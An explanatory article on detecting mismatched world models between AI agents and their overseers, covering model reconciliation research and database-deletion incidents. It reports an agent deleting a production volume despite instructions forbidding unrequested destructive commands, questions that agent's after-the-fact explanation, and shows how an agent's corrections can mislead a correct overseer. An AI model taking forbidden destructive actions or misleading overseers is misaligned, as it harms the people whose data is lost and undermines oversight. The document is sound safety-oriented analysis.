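# Detecting that an AI agent and its overseer hold different world models before the agent acts

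## What it means for an agent and its overseer to hold different world models

An AI agent and its overseer hold different world models when they take different things to be true about the task the agent is about to carry out. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts, for instance by running commands on a company's servers. The overseer is the person who gives the agent its task and can correct or stop it. Each one's world model covers the current state of things, what each possible action will do, what the words of the instruction refer to, and what counts as success. The two can agree on the wording of an instruction and still differ on any of these. A difference that affects what the agent does next is a divergence. Work on finding divergences before they cause harm comes from automated planning, the study of human dialogue, and research on clarifying questions.

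An accident on February 26, 2026 began with a difference of this kind. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to set up a new website with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers and databases and records what exists in a "state file". Grigorev had left the state file on his old laptop, so Terraform began to build duplicates of his existing systems. He stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over an archive containing the old state file, and the agent unpacked it over the current one without his noticing. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy", which removes everything listed in the state file, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items through Amazon's command-line tool. The file now listed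 the live systems of his online course platform, so the command deleted a database holding two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a copy that he could not see and restored the data 24 hours later.

Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a setup mistake that confused the automation about what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev's account allows a narrower diagnosis. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so its session contained the key fact that the state file had changed. Grigorev didn't know this, but he would have understood what it meant. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said that working by hand he would never have unpacked the production file into that folder and then run the command, because he knows exactly what it does. Together, he and the agent had enough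 information to prevent the deletion. They seem to have expected the same wrong outcome from the command, but they differed over which file was in place.

### Three models

An agent's world model, as the term is used here, is whatever information its choice of action depends on, whether that is a settings file it has just read or an association it learned in training. Using the term doesn't imply that the agent has a mind.

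Suppose a small company runs an online shop. Its live database holds customers' orders, and its programmers try out changes in separate test databases. The overseer tells an agent to "clear the old test database". The overseer and the agent each have a picture of the databases. The overseer also has a picture of the agent, and expects it to list what it is about to delete and wait for approval.

In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) write these three models as $\mathcal{M}^R$, the agent's own model (the R stands for robot); $\mathcal{M}^H$, the human's own model; and $\mathcal{M}^R_h$, the human's model of the agent's goals and capabilities. Each party can carry out plans drawn from its own model. The human's model of the agent is only a model of "expectation", and it may predict a plan that the agent cannot carry out. To avoid surprising people,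 an agent therefore needs an estimate of $\mathcal{M}^R_h$, which can also be wrong.

The separation matters because an overseer can understand the databases correctly and still be wrong about the agent. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with a login credential and deleted a storage volume to fix it. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and its instructions prohibited running destructive commands without a request. Crane had relied on the agent to follow those instructions.

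Surprise is a limited clue to this sort of mismatch. People want an explanation when someone's behavior departs from what they expected, but Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the behavior need not be wrong. For example, it is surprising when a toddler makes the best possible chess move. If the shop's agent does something odd, the overseer learns that the two models differ somewhere, but must still find out where they differ and which one is wrong.

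### Four kinds of divergence

The instruction to clear the old test database can go wrong in four ways, depending on which part of the two models differs.

| What differs | Overseer's model | Agent's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | The live shop runs on server A and the test copy on server B | The reverse, taken from a settings file that predates a swap of the two servers | The agent deletes customers' orders |
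| Effects of actions | Nightly backups survive a deletion | Deleting a database on this service deletes its backups as well | The overseer loses data that seemed safe to delete |
| Reference | "The old test database" is the one the team stopped using on Monday | It is the one with the earliest creation date | The agent clears a test database that someone still needs |
| Goal | Clearing means emptying the tables, so that the next trial starts with clean data | Clearing means freeing disk space, so the whole database should go | The table structure disappears and the trial cannot start |

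The party at fault differs from row to row. The agent is wrong about the servers, and the overseer is wrong about the backups. In the reference case, both may know everything about the two databases but take the phrase to mean different ones. (The phrase also presupposes that only one database fits it.) The overseer has the final say on the goal. So correcting the agent is the right response to some divergences but would make others worse.

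Real cases are harder to classify. Grigorev and his agent differed over the current state, but Grigorev's own false belief about effects made the damage greater. He told Rootly it was "completely new information" to him that deleting a managed database on Amazon's service also deletes its backups. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself after the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. That would clearly be an error about effects, but an explanation given afterwards is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a fluent reason that played no part in its original choice. Railway, which hosted the database, offered a similar diagnosis in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which says that an agent often lacks the distinction between production and staging, or has a wrong model of it. Railway had its own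 reasons to focus on the agent, because Railway's interface had carried out the deletion immediately and without a confirmation step.

Plenty of differences between two world models do no harm. If the overseer thinks the test database has forty tables and the agent has counted forty-three, nothing follows, because all of them are to go. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, builds this condition into a definition. Let $M$ be the meaning a speaker intended and $\widehat{M}$ the meaning the listener reconstructed. A misunderstanding exists when

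$$d(M,\widehat{M}) \geq \tau,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two meanings and $\tau$ is the point at which the distance becomes material. It becomes material when it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion from the one the speaker sought. Whether anyone notices plays no part in the definition.

The same test of consequence applies to divergences, with two reservations. Abbaschian gives no way of computing $d$ or $\tau$, so the formula states a criterion but can't yet be used to measure anything. The formula also concerns the meaning of messages, which is narrower than a world model. For example, the agent that confuses the two servers has understood every word of its instruction. Planning researchers instead compare the models themselves and look for differences that change the plan.

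### Conditions that resemble a divergence

Uncertainty is a property of one party's world model, so it doesn't show whether the two parties' models differ. If the overseer no longer knows which server is live, says so, and asks the agent to find out before clearing anything, both are equally unsure and their models match. In the server row of the table, the models differ but the agent has no doubt, so a rule that made it stop whenever its confidence fell below some level would never take effect.

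Wording can be ambiguous without causing divergence. The shop may have two old test databases, but if the overseer and the agent have spent the morning on one of them, both may take "the old test database" to mean that one. Abbaschian treats ambiguity as a property of the message, and counts a misunderstanding only when the listener picks a meaning the speaker did not intend.

An agent can also understand a task the same way as its overseer and still make a mistake in carrying it out. Willison (2025) reproduced Claude's diagnosis, based on the log, of a Claude Code command that deleted most of a user's Mac. The command listed three project folders and then, by accident, the user's entire home directory. Nothing in the diagnosis suggests that the agent thought the home directory was safe to delete. An overseer who read the command would have caught the mistake, but asking such an agent what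 it meant to delete would probably have produced a sincere and reassuring answer.

Conflicting values are a different problem, because the parties can have the same facts and understand each other. Grigorev's agent had advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure apart from the course platform's. He understood the advice but overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. If he and the agent judged the risk to be the same, they disagreed only about whether the saving was worth it. If they judged it differently, a divergence between their world models lay behind the disagreement. The case in the table's goal row is not a conflict of values, because that agent would have kept the tables had it known what they were for. Information would be enough to correct that agent, but not one that knew the overseer wanted the tables and removed them anyway.

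### Why neither party notices

Each party has direct access only to its own model. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, sender and receiver encode and decode messages by known, fixed rules. Abbaschian contrasts this with how people communicate, putting meanings into words and recovering them through private world models that can drift apart without either party noticing. Abbaschian argues that such misunderstandings are becoming more likely, and harder to notice, as AI agents come between the people communicating. Abbaschian also says that an AI agent, unlike a person, holds "a designed and inspectable model". That description fits classical planning programs, whose engineers write the model out as a list of facts and rules for actions, better than it fits agents built on large language models. An overseer can read a language-model agent's files and session logs, but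 much of what the agent assumes is encoded in billions of trained numerical weights.

What usually sends people to check something is doubt, and a party that is confident and wrong has none. Ordinary progress reports do little to create it. When the agent told Grigorev that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them, he thought that this sounded correct, and the later proposal to use Terraform's own command "looked logical". Bayes' rule gives the reason. For any message $e$ that the overseer receives,

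$$\frac{P(\text{differ}\mid e)}{P(\text{match}\mid e)}=\frac{P(e\mid \text{differ})}{P(e\mid \text{match})}\times\frac{P(\text{differ})}{P(\text{match})}.$$

An agent with the wrong state file and an agent with the right one would both report that they were deleting the duplicates. The likelihood ratio for that report is therefore close to one, and the report should barely change the overseer's estimate of whether the agent's model differs from its own. A useful check has to elicit information that would be different if the models differed, such as a list of what the command is about to remove.

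Abbaschian observes that a large divergence is sometimes easier to catch than a small one because it produces more visible inconsistencies. Grigorev encountered both kinds in one evening. When Terraform had no state file, its plan called for about a hundred new resources where he expected five or six, as he told Rootly, and he stopped the run. The swapped file was a single change in a folder, and he saw nothing unexpected.

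Trust makes a check even less likely. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, people ask for fewer explanations from those they trust, even when the behavior puzzles them. Abbaschian also cites experiments by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to start clearing up a misunderstanding when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent. It is hard to say how often divergences go unnoticed, because most of the publicly recorded ones caused a failure.

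### Reversible and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if the overseer can restore the earlier state after noticing the mistake, with acceptable effort and loss. This depends on how long the mistake takes to come to light and how long the means of undoing it remain available. In the PocketOS case, the deletion took nine seconds, and Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but it was already too late for a simple undo. Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, which would have given Crane enough time to undo the deletion. Railway eventually recovered the data, but when Crane wrote about the incident more than thirty hours after the deletion, he was still running the business from a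 three-month-old backup.

If an action is irreversible, comparing the agent's and overseer's world models is useful only before the agent acts, but if it is reversible, finding a divergence afterwards can be good enough. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported in November 2026 that Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago, who recovered them through Dropbox.

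The parties can also be wrong about whether an action is reversible. Grigorev was calm at first because he knew that Amazon made a backup every night. The overseer in the backup row of the table is in the same position, and will approve a deletion with less thought than it deserves. An undo window also helps only if someone notices the loss in time. Someone would notice deleted live orders quickly, because the shop would go down within minutes. But if the agent clears the wrong test database, the loss may not be discovered until a programmer looks for the data three weeks later, long after the 48-hour window has closed. Restoring the data also doesn't undo all the harm. PocketOS's customers spent a Saturday handing out rental cars without their booking records.

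Engineers can prevent a great deal of damage by keeping agents away from anything valuable, and they can do this without discovering what an agent assumed. Grigorev draws roughly this lesson, telling Rootly that the agent should have had no access to the production database. But such limits cannot help when the task requires the dangerous access, as clearing a database does, and the people who set them rely on their own world models, which can also be wrong. Crane had stored the access token that the agent found, believing that it could only manage web domains. The token gave full authority over the company's account, including the power to delete production volumes.

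## Model reconciliation: which differences change the plan

Automated planning is the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal. Its researchers write a world model as a list of statements, so they can compare an agent's model with a person's item by item. Many of the differences they find can be irrelevant to what the agent is about to do. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a difference matters when it makes the agent's plan look worse to the person than some other plan. The paper's aim was to work out what a robot should explain to the people around it, but this test needs only a plan and two models, so an agent can also run it before acting.

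### What a planning model contains

A planning model $\mathcal{M}=\langle \mathcal{D},\mathcal{I},\mathcal{G}\rangle$ consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal. The initial state $\mathcal{I}$ lists the facts that are true at the start, and the goal $\mathcal{G}$ lists the facts that must be true at the end. The domain $\mathcal{D}$ lists the actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, effects, which are the facts it makes true or false, and a cost $c_a$. A plan $\pi$ is a sequence of actions, and its cost in a model is

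$$C(\pi,\mathcal{M})=\begin{cases}\sum_{a\in\pi}c_a & \text{if } \pi \text{ leads from } \mathcal{I} \text{ to } \mathcal{G},\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An optimal plan is one with the lowest cost, written $C^*_{\mathcal{M}}$.

In the online shop example, a disagreement about which server is live belongs in the initial state, a disagreement about backups belongs in the effects of an action, and a disagreement about what "clearing" should achieve belongs in the goal. A disagreement about what a phrase refers to has no separate place in the planning model, because a planner's facts are about named objects. Someone has to decide which database "the old test database" means before planning starts, and two readings of the phrase produce two different goals.

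### The test

The agent computes a plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal in its own model, $\mathcal{M}^R$. The person judges the plan in $\mathcal{M}^R_h$, their model of the agent and its task. The plan and the two models together make up what Chakraborti and colleagues call a model reconciliation problem. The plan needs explaining when

$$C(\pi^*,\mathcal{M}^R_h) > C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R_h}.$$

The left side is the cost of the agent's plan as the person would calculate it, and the right side is the cost of the best plan the person can see. The inequality holds if the agent's plan looks wasteful to the person, or if it looks impossible, since an impossible plan has infinite cost.

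Suppose the shop's agent has mixed up the two servers and plans to delete the database on server A. In the overseer's model, the test copy is on server B, so the plan would leave it in place and fail to reach the goal. The plan therefore has infinite cost in that model, and the agent can discover this before it deletes any orders. The test doesn't show whether the agent or the overseer is wrong about the servers. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the agent's model is correct and that the agent has an accurate copy of the person's model.

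Detecting a mismatch takes much less computation than explaining it. To detect one, the agent solves one extra planning problem, finding the best plan in the person's model, and then compares two plan costs. It needs to search through the differences between the models only if it then wants to know which ones are responsible.

Optimality is a demanding standard for a plan that only has to make sense. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need it, and notes that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which mix continuous quantities such as fuel levels with on-off facts. This means no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan for such a system is optimal. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) suggests accepting a plan if its cost in the person's model is within some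 margin of the best. An overseer would then get no alarms about small detours, but would still get them for plans that look impossible, because those exceed any margin.

### The Fetch robot

The standard example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The robot's task is to carry a block from one place to another, and its best plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. If every action costs 1, the plan costs 4.

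The person's model lacks three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso. In this model, the robot can pick up the block, move and put it down in three actions. The robot's plan has four, so the test raises an alarm before the robot moves.

One correction is enough to justify the robot's plan to the person. Once they learn that moving requires a tucked arm, they can see that the three-step plan fails and that the robot's plan is the best one left. They still lack two of the three facts, but the robot's plan no longer looks wrong to them.

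This agreement is fragile because learning another true fact can undo the explanation. Suppose the person later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it. They would then expect the robot to tuck, crouch, and move, at a total cost of 5. The robot's actual plan has no separate crouch, so it would now appear impossible to them.

Chakraborti and colleagues give a two-part explanation: tucking the arm lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso. Once the person knows both facts, the robot's plan stays optimal in the person's model, whether or not they ever learn that the arm must be tucked.

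However, that explanation would serve an overseer poorly, because the person could still think that crouching with the arm stretched out is good enough. Picking up, crouching, moving and putting down also takes four actions in the corrected model, so the robot's plan passes the test only by tying with one that could tip the robot over. A different pair of facts, that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking lowers the torso, meets the same formal definition and removes the dangerous belief. The definition is based on the number of corrections and doesn't account for what the person might do because of a remaining error.

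### Four kinds of explanation

The Fetch corrections are examples of two of the four kinds of explanation that Chakraborti and colleagues define.

| Kind | What the agent tells the person | In the Fetch example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Every difference about the actions in the plan | All three facts | It can omit a difference that makes some other plan look better |
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | All three facts | It can be very long |
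| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal in the person's model | Moving requires a tucked arm | Later information can undo it |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections after which the plan stays optimal, whatever other differences the person learns of | Tucking lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso | It takes longer to compute in most cases |

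A plan patch covers only the robot's own plan, so it can leave a person preferring a plan that won't work. For example, if the person believes in a shortcut that rubble has since blocked, an explanation that covers only the robot's route leaves out the rubble, and the person still prefers the shortcut.

### Searching through models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the algorithm treats each model as a set of statements such as "moving has the precondition that the arm is tucked". It starts from the person's model and makes one change at a time, adding a statement from the agent's model or removing one that the agent's model lacks. After each change, it computes the best plan in the edited model and checks whether the agent's plan is equally good. It tries all single changes before any pair, and all pairs before any set of three, so the first set of changes that passes this check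 is the shortest explanation. To save time, it begins with changes that concern actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the person expects.

For Fetch, the algorithm has three single changes to try. If it adds only that tucking lowers the torso, the three-step plan still works in the person's model and is shorter than the robot's. If it adds only the requirement of a lowered torso, the robot's plan becomes impossible in the person's model. If it adds only the requirement of a tucked arm, the robot's plan becomes the best one in the person's model, and the search ends.

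The search for a minimally monotonic explanation works in the opposite direction, starting from the agent's model and looking for the largest set of facts it can remove while the plan remains optimal at every step. The remaining facts are the explanation. From Fetch's full model, the algorithm can remove either of the two requirements for moving, but removing both makes the three-step plan available again. It can't remove the fact that tucking lowers the torso, because then the plan fails. The person therefore needs to know that tucking lowers the torso and at least one of the requirements for moving.

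Chakraborti and colleagues tried both searches on three standard planning domains, with four problems in each. They created the person's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the agent's model.

| Domain | Differences in total | Corrections, minimally complete | Corrections, minimally monotonic | Seconds, minimally complete | Seconds, minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
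| BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 12–127 | 305–1,101 |
| Rover (collecting samples) | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics (moving packages) | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 9–14 |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, most of the differences did not affect the plan, so an agent that reported all ten would have made the two or three relevant ones hard to find. In Logistics, nearly every difference affected the plan, so the test left the person with almost as many to review. How much the test filters out therefore depends on the task. It may also depend on the kind of mistake, since random deletions are unlikely to resemble the false beliefs that real overseers hold.

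The number of possible sets of corrections doubles with each additional difference, and the algorithm must solve a planning problem for every set it tries. On one BlocksWorld problem, the search took 18 seconds with 3 differences, 109 seconds with 5, 600 seconds with 7, and about 6,850 seconds, nearly two hours, with 10. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, traced the difficulty to the problem itself, which they placed in a class called $\Sigma^P_2$. Solving a problem in this class means deciding whether some choice exists that holds up against every possible response. Here the choice is a short set of corrections, which must hold up against every other plan that might turn out to be better.

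Better algorithms can still help in practice. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, translated the problem into logic and far outperformed the 2017 search when the explanations were long or the models very different. But Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, say most methods still rely on blind breadth-first search. One of their two alternatives treats the task as a game in which a leader proposes an explanation and a follower checks whether it is valid, so that existing planning software can solve it.

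### Doing what the person expects

An agent whose plan fails the test doesn't have to explain it. In explicable planning, the agent instead looks for a plan that works in its own model and costs close to the minimum in the person's, even if the agent pays more for it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combined the two approaches. Their agent chooses a plan and a set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ that together make the plan optimal in the person's corrected model, and among such pairs it minimizes

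$$|\mathcal{E}|+\alpha\,\bigl|C(\pi,\mathcal{M}^R)-C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R}\bigr|.$$

The first term is the number of corrections, and the second is the extra cost to the agent, weighted by $\alpha$. The agent takes whichever plan needs the least explaining when $\alpha$ is zero, but keeps its own best plan and gives whatever explanation that plan needs when $\alpha$ is large.

In one of their examples, a robot searches a damaged building for a commander whose map predates the damage. The commander expects it to take a route that is now blocked. The robot's optimal route runs through a passage opened by a collapsed wall, and explaining it requires three corrections to the map. The robot could instead clear rubble from a corridor the commander knows about. That plan is less efficient but requires only one correction, that the expected route is blocked. Every plan in this case needs some explanation,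 as with Fetch, which cannot safely do what the person expects.

Plans that need less explanation can have a much higher cost. In tests with human participants, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while plans that matched the person's expectations had a cost of 16 and needed no explanation. The higher cost might be justified when a poor radio link makes it hard for the robot to send explanations.

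Explicable planning avoids surprising the person but leaves their mistaken beliefs uncorrected. This is a drawback in a safeguard, and the costs don't measure it. A commander who is never told about the blocked corridors may later send a human rescuer down one of them.

### How people used the explanations

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas on people, using a simulated version of the search-and-rescue task. In the first of two studies, 22 participants played the robot. Each saw the true map, a route, and a teammate's outdated map, and had to mark changes on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the route was correct and as short as possible. They did this for 12 routes.

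The 12 participants who received no further instructions mostly marked every difference. The other 10, whom the researchers asked to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimally complete explanations. So people can find the differences that matter, but they seem to do it only when they have a reason to be brief. The study is weaker evidence that people naturally explain plans by correcting models, because the task was to annotate a map. Many participants also wrote comments, for instance comparing the costs of different routes.

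Some participants left out corrections that the teammate could infer from events. If a robot has already driven down a corridor that the teammate thought was blocked, the teammate can work out that the corridor was clear. Leaving out the correction is reasonable after the fact, but before an irreversible action, the overseer could need it.

In the second study, 27 participants played the commander. The researchers warned them that their maps might differ from the robot's. For each of 12 maps, participants judged whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong answer lost 20, and asking for an explanation lost 5. Participants could skip a map without penalty. The great majority of those who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly.

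The decision to ask was much less reliable. Participants asked for explanations about a third of the time even when the plan was already optimal on their own map. They also failed to ask around 40% of the time when the plan was not optimal on their map, as Sreedharan and colleagues reported in their 2021 article on the same studies. These rates can go into Bayes' rule as likelihood ratios:

$$\frac{P(\text{asks}\mid\text{differ})}{P(\text{asks}\mid\text{match})}\approx\frac{0.60}{0.33}\approx 1.8,\qquad \frac{P(\text{doesn't ask}\mid\text{differ})}{P(\text{doesn't ask}\mid\text{match})}\approx\frac{0.40}{0.67}\approx 0.6.$$

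If there were a 50% chance of a relevant difference beforehand, there would still be about a 38% chance of one when a participant didn't ask. The figures are rough, because only 40 of the cases involved plans that already fitted the participant's map, and the scoring rewarded caution. Overseers who haven't been warned that their information may be out of date would probably ask less often. An agent that waits for its overseer to question a plan is therefore relying on a weak signal.

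*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes differences between models from differences in the ability to work out what follows from a model. People are imperfect planners, so a commander with a perfectly accurate map can still overlook the shortest route and ask why the robot took it. Corrections to the map wouldn't help that commander, who needs to see why the other routes are longer.

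Some newer systems nevertheless start from the person's question. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. When the user asks why the robot can't pick up a purple mug, a language model checks the request against the robot's lists of objects it knows, objects it can currently see, and actions it can perform. It may find a "false divergence", where the question implies a mismatch but the robot could do as asked. Besch and colleagues object to the usual focus on whether plans are optimal, and their robot explains differences about the current state directly. But the comparison begins only after a user notices something odd.

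### When the plan is the same and the outcome is not

The cost test can miss a disagreement about what a plan will do, because it compares how good the plan looks in two models. This is a serious limitation for oversight.

Suppose the shop's overseer tells the agent to delete the old test database. The agent can delete it directly at a cost of 1, or first copy the backups elsewhere and then delete it at a cost of 2. The overseer believes that backups survive a deletion. The agent's model says, correctly, that the service removes them too. The stated goal is only that the database should be gone, so direct deletion is the best plan in both models:

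$$C(\pi^*,\mathcal{M}^R)=C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R}=1,\qquad C(\pi^*,\mathcal{M}^R_h)=C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R_h}=1.$$

The test finds nothing to explain, and the agent deletes backups that the overseer expected to keep.

If the overseer had included keeping the backups in the goal, the agent would have copied them first. The test would then have raised an alarm, because in the overseer's model the copying is unnecessary and the plan takes two steps where one would do. But people tend not to mention things they think are safe, and the overseer thought the backups were safe because of the false belief.

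Explicable planning does not help here, because the overseer expects the agent to delete directly. Grigorev's accident was similar. Running "terraform destroy" would have been a good plan if the state file he thought was in place had been there, so testing the plan alone would not have caught the mistake.

The remedy is to compare predicted outcomes as well as plans. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, define goal state divergence as the set of facts on which two final states differ: the one the person expects, and the one the robot will bring about. If $\delta_{\mathcal{M}}(\mathcal{I},\pi)$ is the state that results from carrying out $\pi$ in model $\mathcal{M}$, the comparison for a single plan is

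$$\delta_{\mathcal{M}^R}(\mathcal{I}^R,\pi)\;\Delta\;\delta_{\mathcal{M}^R_h}(\mathcal{I}^R_h,\pi),$$

where $\Delta$ picks out the facts that are true in one state but not the other. In the database example, the only such fact is that the backups exist.

In the paper's own example, a greenhouse robot waters plants with a hose when the person expected a watering can. Water hits the heat lamps, which shatter and start a fire. The cost test would have caught this case because the person didn't know the robot could use a hose, so the plan would have seemed impossible to them. The definition also covers cases such as the backups, where both parties have the same plan in mind.

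Sikes and colleagues calculate the largest and smallest differences between the final states that any pair of plans could produce, without assuming that anyone knows which plan the person has in mind. They then look for changes to the surroundings, such as removing the hose, that reduce those differences. If the largest possible difference is zero, the outcomes must match. However, the calculation includes plans that nobody would consider, so the upper limit can be much too high. An agent about to carry out a particular plan can more simply run that plan through both models. Sreedharan and colleagues considered this in 2021, as an extension of VAL, a program that simulates a plan to check that it works. They found it inadequate as an explanation because it doesn't show why other plans would be worse. An overseer who wants to know what the agent is about to delete has less need for that comparison.

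Comparing outcomes has limits too. It would have helped Grigorev only if the agent had worked out what the newly unpacked file meant for the command. A comparison of final states also misses harm that occurs during the plan, such as the shop being offline for an hour, unless the model includes a fact that records it. It produces false alarms as well. Running Fetch's plan through both original models leaves the robot's torso lowered in one and not in the other, a difference the person has no reason to care about. To recognize that a lost backup matters and a lowered torso doesn't, the agent has to know which outcomes the overseer cares about, and the stated goal often leaves them out.

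## Obtaining the human's model and finding out which model is wrong

Model reconciliation assumes that the agent has an accurate copy of the person's model and that the agent's own model is correct. An agent working on a company's servers can't rely on either assumption, because nobody has written down the overseer's beliefs and the agent may have taken its facts from an outdated file.

### How an agent can correct an overseer who is right

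Suppose again that the online shop's agent has mixed up the two servers after reading an old settings file and plans to delete the live database on server A. The overseer knows which server is live, so the plan fails the reconciliation test, and the method has worked so far.

The agent then looks for the smallest set of corrections that would make its plan optimal in the overseer's model. Every correction comes from the agent's model, so the agent tells the overseer that the test copy is on server A. The overseer hasn't looked at the servers for a week and knows that the agent has just read the settings, so accepts the correction. The plan now passes the test, and the agent deletes the customers' orders. Running the test again would not have caught the error, because the agent had already copied it into the overseer's model.

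The procedure in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* makes the same assumption in every round. The human proposes a plan, the agent explains why it won't work, and the human updates their model and proposes another, until the human has no plans left. This suits its intended setting, where the human may not know that a location is inaccessible or how quantities such as fuel change. In the shop, the agent would begin by rejecting the overseer's correct plan.

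An agent that is usually more reliable than its overseer can still be wrong in many of their disagreements. Suppose a fact has two possible values, such as which of two servers is live. The agent is wrong about such facts with probability $p$ and the overseer with probability $q$, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

$$P(\text{agent wrong}\mid\text{disagree})=\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}.$$

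If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and the overseer 10% of the time, the agent is wrong in about 16% of their disagreements, which is far too high a risk for deleting a database. A disagreement is a reason to look at the servers, for instance to see which one has received orders in the last hour.

### Learning the person's model through dialogue

An agent that doesn't have the person's model can learn parts of it by proposing explanations and studying the replies. *On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022) gives an algorithm for this. In each round, the robot sends a plan and a set of corrections. The person can accept the plan, point out that some corrections are redundant, explain why the plan still can't be carried out, or offer a shorter plan.

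In their main example, block *a* sits on block *b*, and the goal is to have *b* on *a*. The robot's plan has four steps: lift *a* off *b*, put it on the table, pick up *b*, and stack it on *a*. The person replies that stacking *b* on *a* is enough. The robot checks this one-step plan in its own model, where it fails because the robot isn't holding *b*. The robot can now tell that the person's model lacks this requirement, and explains that it must be holding a block before it can stack it.

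The person accepts this and offers a two-step plan of picking up *b* and then stacking it on *a*. That plan also fails because *a* is still on top of *b*, so the robot adds that a block must be clear before the robot can pick it up. The person then agrees that four steps are necessary.

The two models still differ. The person doesn't know that a block can be lifted off another only if it is directly on it. This difference didn't affect the plan, so the robot has no way to notice it. Dung and Son show it appearing in a later task, where *a* is on *b*, *b* is on *c*, and the person proposes to lift *a* off *c*. Agreement at the end of such a dialogue therefore applies only to the plan under discussion.

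The method assumes that both parties are truthful, understand each other perfectly, and describe the task with the same set of facts. It treats the person's model as an approximation of the robot's, so if an overseer objects that server A holds live orders, the robot can use that reply only to work out which correction the overseer needs next. In Dung and Son's system, a program plays the human. If the robot's corrections apply and its plan can be carried out, the program computes an optimal plan to compare with it, which most overseers could not do.

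An agent can also track how sure it is about the person's beliefs. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) estimates probabilities for these beliefs from the arguments a person has made in past dialogues. The agent assigns a probability to each combination of facts the person might believe, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which a particular statement is true to get the probability that the person believes it. The agent could then treat "the overseer probably thinks backups survive" differently from a belief the overseer has stated.

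### When the person can argue back

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a dialogue in which the person can challenge the agent's reasons. An argument is a smallest consistent set of premises that proves a claim, and a counterargument is an argument that contradicts another. The person can ask for support, the agent can provide it, and each can refute what the other has said. The dialogue ends when the person has no more questions or counterarguments.

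This procedure changes only the person's knowledge base, although it looks like one in which either side could turn out to be wrong. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every dialogue that ends is "successful", meaning that the agent's arguments, once added to the person's knowledge base, lead to the agent's conclusion. In their worked example, the person refutes one of the agent's premises, the agent has no counterargument, and both sides then acknowledge that they understand each other. The update adds the refuted premise to the person's knowledge base and removes the rule the person used to refute it.

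This result is reasonable because the knowledge base represents what the person thinks the agent knows, $\mathcal{M}^R_h$, and not the person's own view of the world, $\mathcal{M}^H$. The purpose is for the person to understand the agent's decision, even if they still disagree with it. The shop's overseer could learn that the agent thinks server A is the test server, yet still believe that it is the live one.

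The shop's agent did damage because its statement about server A changed the overseer's beliefs about the servers, although it was good evidence only of the agent's own beliefs. An agent can reduce this risk by giving its source. If it says "the settings file from March lists server A as the test server" instead of "the test copy is on server A", an overseer who remembers a swap in April can find the mistake.

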